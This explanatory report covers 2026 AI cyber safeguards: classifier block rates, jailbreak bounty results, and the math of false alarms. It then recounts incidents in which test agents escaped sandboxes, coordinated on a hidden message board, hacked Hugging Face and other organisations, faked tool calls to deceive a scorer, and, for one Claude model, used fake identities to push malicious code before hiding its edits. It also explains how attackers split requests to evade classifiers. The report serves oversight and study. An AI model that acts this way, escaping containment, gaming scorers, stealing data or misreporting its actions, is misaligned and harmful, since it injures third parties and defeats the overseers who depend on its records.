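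OpenAI similarly launched the public version of GPT-6 Astra with defensive tasks such as secure code review available and exploit creation blocked, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity. It planned to open advanced security work to a group of testers first, then to members of its Daybreak Blue access programme. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the new restrictions also include monitoring of tool use.

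The two companies adopted similar restrictions even though they had rated their models quite differently. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical". Anthropic had not yet seen novel offensive capability, so it put the model behind Fable 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, but it still decided to block offensive use.

### Block rates and false alarms

In tests, refusal training alone stopped the model from helping with most harmful requests, but not all. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages, with the classifiers off. The model avoided helping with 94.67% of them when it had no extra instructions, and 99.53% when it had the standing instructions from Anthropic's consumer app. It refused none of the harmless requests in the first set-up and 0.34% in the second. These scores are only a rough guide to hacking, because the requests covered 16 policy areas and most of the difference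 between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs.

The classifiers flag nearly all runs in tests where the aim is plainly to attack. Anthropic ran the Fable 5 classifiers on ExploitBench, a benchmark where the model must build exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. They flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns (exchanges between the model and its tools), and an attacker would keep whatever the stronger model had produced by then. OpenAI's default filters stopped most of GPT-5.5's runs on ExploitGym before the first tool call. The two benchmarks' tasks differ too much to tell whose classifiers are better.

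Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them. By September, Fable 5.1's classifiers had reached the maximum score on Anthropic's own set of harmful examples, so the set had become too easy to be informative.

The safeguards behind these results also cause false alarms. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, its less restricted version, on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking. The share of tasks interrupted was probably higher than 5.1%, because Opus 4.8 takes over interrupted tasks and can finish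 some of them.

Fable 5.1's 0% refusal rate on harmless requests doesn't reflect these interruptions, because it comes from tests without the classifiers. Programmers using the product get the model and the classifiers together. In July, users of Fable 5 complained that the model had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm found within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

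OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's examples of harmful requests to agents involve violence and fraud, so the result isn't enough to judge how well Astra refuses hacking requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. This warning applies equally to tests of safeguards.

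### How much effort a jailbreak took

Block rates on a fixed set of requests don't show what happens when a skilled person keeps trying. Anthropic has given outside testers hacking tasks and asked them to get the model to complete those tasks. The results below are from its June and September system cards. Several of the June tests used Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

| Tester | Safeguards | Effort | Result |
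|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete attack |
| Public bug bounty | Similar to Fable 5 | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
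| Trajectory Labs | Similar to Fable 5 | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak | One Firefox exploit, plus several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Similar to Fable 5 | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | Automated attacks on 200 questions | Useful answers to two, both dual use |

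The bounty results probably make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Real attackers can automate their attacks through the API, the connection that lets other software use the model, and can return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Bounty participants could do neither. Anthropic therefore built an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns with the model and could rewind. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its normal safeguards. It got Fable 5 to complete 5%. Older Claude models were capable of the tasks, so the drop was due to the safeguards.

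AISI, which chose its own methods, got a less favorable result. It warned that it had worked on a compressed schedule and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks, so the hours do not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. A few days of expert work is a serious obstacle for a lone hacktivist but a minor one for a state group that can build its own attack framework, at least until the provider discovers the jailbreak and blocks it.

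What a jailbreak unlocks matters as much as how long it takes to find. A narrow jailbreak gets one kind of help from the model, while a universal one works on most or all hacking tasks. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4 with four components: how much the jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily attackers can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero overall. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe then but would score zero today, because scanners already detect that flaw.

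Fable 5 went offline three days after its launch because of a dispute over the severity of a finding by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic then tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

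This supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, though the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

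### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 1,000 are malicious, and the classifier flags 950 of them, along with 9,999 of the 9,999,000 harmless requests. Only about 8.7% of the 10,949 flagged requests are malicious.

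If m is the share of requests that are malicious, d the share of those that the classifier catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

m × d / (m × d + (1 − m) × f)

Catching every malicious request (d = 100%) would raise the figure only to 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 48.7%. Providers therefore gain a lot from reducing false alarms, even if they care only about catching attackers.

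A provider that banned every account on its first flag would therefore shut out more than ten innocent users for each malicious one. Passing a single request to a weaker model harms an innocent user much less than a ban does, so a provider can do that on weak evidence and reserve bans for stronger evidence. In practice, people who defend networks for a living will trigger false alarms often, while someone planning a holiday hardly ever will.

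### Judging fragments, sessions and accounts

The classifier can catch 95% of malicious requests only if they look malicious. An attacker can avoid detection by dividing the work into small requests that each look harmless, as GTG-1002 did. A request to explain how a login system stores passwords, for example, could come from a student, a developer or a thief. If the classifier blocked every such request, it would block much of ordinary programming.

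Suppose a campaign consists of 200 such requests, each with a 2% chance of triggering a flag. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one flag is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. But if the misses are fully correlated, so that a disguise that works once works every time, the probability stays at 2%.

Real campaigns probably fall between these extremes. For example, if half of all attackers have a disguise that never fails and the other half have a 4% chance of being flagged on each request, the average is 2% per request, but the classifier catches only about half of the campaigns. A provider therefore can't use the catch rate on single requests to predict how many campaigns it will catch. A universal jailbreak is also much worse than a narrow one because it makes the misses correlated, whereas a narrow jailbreak is likely to fail at the next step.

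Long sessions catch out innocent people too. A legitimate user who sends 200 requests, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has about an 18% chance of at least one flag. A provider can reduce this by waiting for several flags before it acts on an account. If flags are independent and 1 account in 10,000 is running a 200-request campaign, the results are as follows:

| Flags needed | Campaigns caught | Legitimate users caught | Share of caught accounts that are malicious |
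|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 18% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 91% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 76% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 4 | 57% | 0.006% | 51% |

Combining many weak flags, each nearly useless alone, gives an analyst usable evidence but misses more campaigns. The real gain would be smaller, because false alarms also come in clusters. A security engineer who triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again the same afternoon. Counting flags also doesn't help against a disguise that never triggers any.

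That requires the provider to assess the requests together. Suppose an attacker is just 5% more likely than a legitimate user to send each of the 200 requests in a session. One such request barely changes the odds that the user is an attacker and wouldn't justify a block. But if all 200 provide independent evidence, they multiply the odds by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, which raises a 1-in-10,000 probability to about 63%. In practice, the requests reveal some of the same information, so the evidence would build up more slowly.

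There is some evidence that Anthropic's safeguards already do this within a conversation. In June, 10a Labs found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together. In a test involving a covert influence campaign, Anthropic's reviewers saw the model behind Fable 5 itself decline late requests because of what the earlier ones had put together. The reviewers found the September model less consistent, as it sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

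In the Trajectory Labs test of Fable 5.1, the testers reported 11 possible breaks of its safeguards. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work on fixing a flaw, and that in the other ten the testers had split the task into requests that its rules allow. Those requests did not tell Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked requests that did state the aim. Six of the ten attempts produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

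Anthropic expects that the weaker model could have produced comparable results without Fable's help, which would mean the testers gained little from Fable. But it doesn't report running the weaker model alone on those tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The successes also took a lot of manual work and did not carry over from one task to another.

To catch an attacker who starts a new conversation for each piece of an attack, the provider has to keep records and compare them across an account. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes a 30-day retention period for safety monitoring. This gives Anthropic time to link requests that looked harmless when they arrived, but customers have to accept that Anthropic keeps their data for that long.

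The sign to look for in those records is software that links the stages of an attack and runs them with little human input. Such software set GTG-1002 apart, and Anthropic found it a more durable sign of danger than the stage of the attack at which a user turned to AI. An attacker who spreads the work over several accounts or providers can still keep the full pattern out of any one set of records.

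## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face

Providers turn off real-time classifiers when they measure how well a model can hack, so the classifiers can't stop an attack during those tests. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test with the classifiers off reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face and copied private data and code, though nobody had told them to leave the test.

### The test and its safeguards

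The test was ExploitGym, an exploit-writing benchmark whose results help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI ran the agents without its cyber classifiers, the standing instructions that customers' agents get, or the automatic reviewer that checks those agents' riskier actions. That left the sandbox as the main barrier between the agents and other people's computers.

Two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model was about the same size as Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and about 5% to Sol. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that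 evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them investigate on its premises.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, which had no direct internet connection. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service from JFrog, to download software from the internet and pass it to them. Many sandboxes shared that copy, and at first they also shared a login. A flaw in the service could therefore give the agents internet access, and anything one agent managed to write to the service could reach the others.

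### Warnings from May to July

The package service had been failing as a barrier for two months before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began testing the research model on 7 May. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the service became a message board. The agents didn't need to hack anything to do this, because the shared login allowed them to write files.

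On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in the service and reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed both the board and the forbidden internet access at about that time. OpenAI does not mention any response in its account.

A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a different flaw to become administrators of the package service. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, since responders already knew about both uses of the service that later made it possible.

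The agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and add-ons that let the agents run commands. They took the service offline, and by the end of the next day they had built a new copy, blocked the flaws they knew about and removed the shared login from new jobs. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Repairing the compromised server did not change the agents' reasons to look for a way out. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

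### From the package service to Hugging Face

The repairs held for about a day at most. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached a public website through the rebuilt service, and later that day they set up a new message board in the service. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. The second agent then got past OpenAI's network controls by exploiting the package service. Agents also took over a test environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, which gave them a more convenient base for running programs online. Modal's own platform remained secure.

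Agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. They got in as follows:

- 10 July: an agent found 14 leaked Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that they allowed changes to the site and posted them on the message board.
- 11 July, morning: the agents uploaded a malicious dataset, which caused a Hugging Face production server to reveal internal credentials.
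- 11 July, afternoon: an agent ran its own commands on one of the servers, called workers, that process datasets. Agents eventually did this on 41 production workers.
- Night of 11 July: agents gained full control of at least one underlying machine and administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that run software together. They also created a program with high privileges in a second cluster.
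- 12 and 13 July: agents copied private data, used stolen credentials to join Hugging Face's internal network and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one repository and proposed adding the change to the main code, but nobody accepted it.

The agents went from running commands on one worker to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. The fastest thefts by ShinyHunters affiliates took less time, but a person directed those.

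Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with public models or datasets. The agents also used leaked credentials for four accounts on other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two.

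At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its lockout is the only safeguard known to have stopped any of the agents, and much of the activity had already ended by then, possibly by accident.

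### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent system had carried out the whole attack but not whose system it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving the package service. By then, agents had also broken into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began shutting down ExploitGym about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). In its own investigation, Hugging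 Face had seen the address of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI's tools had flagged the agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in. It accepts that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. The alerts that reached responders came mostly from tools that watch networks and servers. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it had mainly used them on internal coding work, not on research runs like these. This gap mattered because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI has since tested whether its production safeguards would have caught the agents.

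### A message board with 1,200 agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents from 7 July, some with enough compute to run for days. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them had used the main message board by 13 July and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The board began when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. The agent had worked out that the flaw in its task could not give it the flag, and had noticed traces of other agents in the package service. Within about three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. The next morning, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first one's notes and began handing out work. It sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts of the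 work to others.

The agents also developed rules for working together. Agents could hold or veto an action, and some "owned" shared resources. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead.

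A sandbox is much harder to secure when agents can share discoveries. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that one agent in 10,000 would find a way out by itself. If 20,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Probably only a few would escape on their own, but the first could use a message board to explain the method to all the others. A test with a single agent would be very unlikely to reveal the problem.

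Some agents put the board ahead of their own tasks. Agents that were nearly out of budget volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chance of a passing score, and others pressed them to keep their promises. One agent agreed to an experiment on condition of "permadeath", meaning it could not recover if the experiment failed. A poor score is one of the few penalties a provider can impose on a model, and these agents accepted it. However, many of them already expected to fail, so they may not have thought they were giving up much.

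### Stealing the answers or fooling the scorer

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken in to get test solutions and were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Its August report also describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could calculate the right answer to any task. This was more than two days before the break-in.

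The agents kept going because they thought the flag was not enough. The benchmark's paper describes a second check, on whether the agent used the intended flaw. The agents expected to fail this check, so they looked for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and hoped to find out from Hugging Face's systems how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment and list every reason the agents gave:

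| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or other agents' records were the main motive for around 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's explanation is therefore incomplete but not wrong, since many agents did want solutions and OpenAI also reports attempts to hide cheating from the scorer. But the METR and Redwood explanation fits the order of events better, because the agents on the board could already calculate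 the flags when they attacked.

These agents attacked Hugging Face to get past the second check, but OpenAI had left that check out of its version of the test. Any of the agents could have received full marks by submitting a calculated flag. If they had known this, OpenAI might have seen only some suspiciously high scores.

What OpenAI needs to fix depends on which explanation is right. If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, keeping the answers out of reach might have been enough. An agent that is trying to deceive the scorer also has a reason to tamper with evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators examined contained faked tool calls, where the record showed one command but the agent had run another. All the examples they found were small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found very little reasoning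 about how to fool people. But people investigating an incident use the same records, so a trick meant for the scorer could mislead them too.

### Whether the agents knew they were out of bounds

The prompts told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. In the sample Wijk and colleagues checked, agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and none concluded that it was allowed. One agent explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These statements make the case clearer than the incidents in which models attacked real organisations after a prompt described an offline simulation. Better instructions about what was real would probably not have stopped these agents.

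Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent asked on the board for permission to email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack soon after it began.

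The investigators also searched for agents that thought of warning a human. They found between three and six, none of which tried to do so. Some reasoned that reporting the problem was not their job, and others saw no way to report it. Giving agents an obvious way to report problems would be easy, although agents that wanted the cheating to succeed would have little reason to use it.

### The causes OpenAI found

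Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By a simple calculation, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

More than 198 of the tasks may be impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. The figures may differ because some of OpenAI's correct answers exploited other flaws, which its version of the test did not check for.

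OpenAI's models rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and they turned to more forbidden methods as they went on. Agents with higher reasoning effort, which lets a model generate more text while it works on a problem, were more likely to use the message board. OpenAI had set the reasoning effort of some of these agents far above what its products allow, to find the limit of their abilities. Extra effort gives an agent more time to exhaust the permitted approaches and more chances to discover the board, so the result doesn't necessarily show that longer reasoning made the agents less willing to follow rules.

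Training had also rewarded similar behaviour, making it more likely in future. OpenAI found that one agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one, so the agent took control of its machine and changed the time directly.

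Broken tasks are especially harmful here. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the average score for the same task and reinforces attempts that score above it. Suppose that 100 agents attempt an impossible task, 99 fail honestly and score 0, and one cheats without being caught and scores 1. The average is 0.01, so training reinforces the cheating, which scored 0.99 above average, and slightly discourages honesty, which scored 0.01 below. If the task were solvable, honest attempts could also score 1, which would raise the average and reduce the cheat's advantage. OpenAI tries to repair broken training tasks but says that it can't catch them all at the scale of its training.

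OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the agents probed their environment in forbidden ways more often as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. The research model had also trained during the weeks when agents had a message board and internet access through the package service. OpenAI missed the warning in the May incidents, and leaving the board in place probably also helped teach the model to look for another one.

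The attack was unusually large, but the conditions behind it were less rare than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In May, agents with blocked tasks had already left each other messages and got onto the internet.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue," which many headlines had used. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. "It’s not gone rogue." He thought the agent had simply cheated. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, made a similar point in Fortune (2026), saying that the agent "wasn’t trying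 to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously while it explored what it could do.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, takes a more serious view of the agents' behavior. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she compares them to students who steal the answer key, then look for the surveillance footage and try to replace it. She was surprised by how obsessively the agents thought about the scorer.

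Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took a position between these two. He told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" was accurate if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. This seems the best use of the word. OpenAI had asked for exploits of particular programs, and the agents knew that Hugging Face was not one of them, so it is hard to say they only did what they were asked. OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But nearly everything they did was connected to passing the test. The best evidence of any wider goal is that they helped each other to their own disadvantage, and training in teamwork may explain that.

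Woodward also spoke five weeks before the METR and Redwood findings came out. He knew about a break-in to steal answers, but not about the message board or the faked records.

The argument about the word reflects a disagreement about what to fix. If the agents were only following instructions too eagerly, the fault lies mainly with the people who ran the test. Woodward thought letting the agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless", and a critic in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* blamed OpenAI for weak sandboxes and for not watching the models closely enough to stop them. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the security start-up Abundant Security, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from the outside world completely.

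Cotra considers relying on stronger sandboxes alone a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will find new holes. The early July repairs support her view, since they lasted about a day. But the rebuilt package service was still connected to the internet, so its failure doesn't show that agents could escape from a sandbox with no internet connection. Complete isolation would have protected Hugging Face even if the agents had behaved just as badly. It would not have stopped them from cheating, and it is impractical for agents whose work requires the internet.

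### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI decided what the outside researchers could investigate. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they saw were from 7 July or later. It excluded the events in May, the later attack on its own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report.

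Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage was gone and the investigators had only days to read the documents. The comparison is partly fair, because the researchers could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack. OpenAI also told them that its switch to a new package service on 6 July had erased the earlier message board, although OpenAI's report says it preserved the old service's storage.

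Wijk and colleagues acknowledge many of their investigation's limits. They worked at OpenAI for six days and could read only a small part of the material, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Those agents made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but they can't rule it out. The findings about the number of agents and messages are probably more reliable than those about motives, which depend more on an AI's judgement.

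The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where the report notes it.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice. After the second visit, they had about 285 records, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90%. The researchers discovered only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked tool calls, so they would have missed one of their most worrying findings if they had stopped earlier.

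Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail. It could also have kept the outside researchers away. But an investigation that depends on a company's permission covers only what the company agrees to show. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, which OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose. The questions outside the researchers' scope included whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern.

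## Claude's unauthorised actions in tests by Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. On 28 July, AISI caught a Claude model attacking a real software project in a separate test.

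The agents at Hugging Face knew they were acting outside their permitted limits, but the Claude models mostly wrote that their targets were part of an exercise. Anthropic and AISI have since run experiments to test how far those statements explain the attacks.

### Break-ins during Irregular's exercises

Irregular had built the exercises, which were all capture-the-flag tasks against fictional companies. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic had switched off its cyber classifiers for the tests, though the models still had their safety training.

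The July review missed some runs. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million records, gave 9.2 million of them a closer check, and found nothing else as serious. That makes four incidents in seven runs:

| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | It accidentally cut off its own target | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's data | It used up its allowance of text |
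| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't get the flag, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | In that run, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A document in the exercise mentioned a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name and used credentials it stole | The session timed out |
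| Internal research model (one run) | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into a company's web application | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The models used simple methods, exploiting weak passwords and web addresses that required no login. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets, read credentials from an exposed debugging page and used SQL injection, an old method of inserting database commands into a website's input. Even so, the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

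Mythos 5 made the most elaborate attempt, which was to publish its package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the fictional company would install it. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number, but eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI accepted. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to open the scanning company's live database.

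Anthropic is not sure whether publishing a package was the intended solution. If it was, the exercise called for an attack that was safe only on a closed network.

### The fake contributors on GitHub

AISI ran seven models in 122 runs between 25 and 28 July to compare an old cyber range with a new one. The models had internet access, and the providers' classifiers were off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

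In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub. It submitted the code as a proposed change, researched the project's maintainers, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

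The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it. A member of the public, also suspicious, opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting harm but said it was narrowly avoided in several cases, because people's vigilance stopped the attacks and no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when a security tool flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The tool was part of AISI's general security monitoring, and AISI was not monitoring the agents for out-of-scope actions while they worked.

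Two details make this incident more worrying than the ones at Irregular. The agent on GitHub rewrote its own history when challenged, while Anthropic had found no attempt to hide evidence in the Irregular runs. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. This was a much smaller version of the message board OpenAI's agents had built earlier that month.

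### Why the counts are not rates for ordinary use

The 17 actions by Mythos 5 came from nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The equivalent figures were one of 35 runs (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. The gap between Mythos 5 and the rest is large enough to take seriously. The 21% figure is less useful, even as a rate for this test, because the runs weren't independent. Later agents were more likely to misbehave once one agent had left accounts and instructions in public. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity, so they are more like steps in one attack than 19 separate incidents.

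Unlike the testers, ordinary users don't usually tell a model to break into a network, and they can't turn off the classifiers. Their tasks are rarely impossible, and few leave an agent running for the 10 to 34 hours the Irregular runs lasted. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

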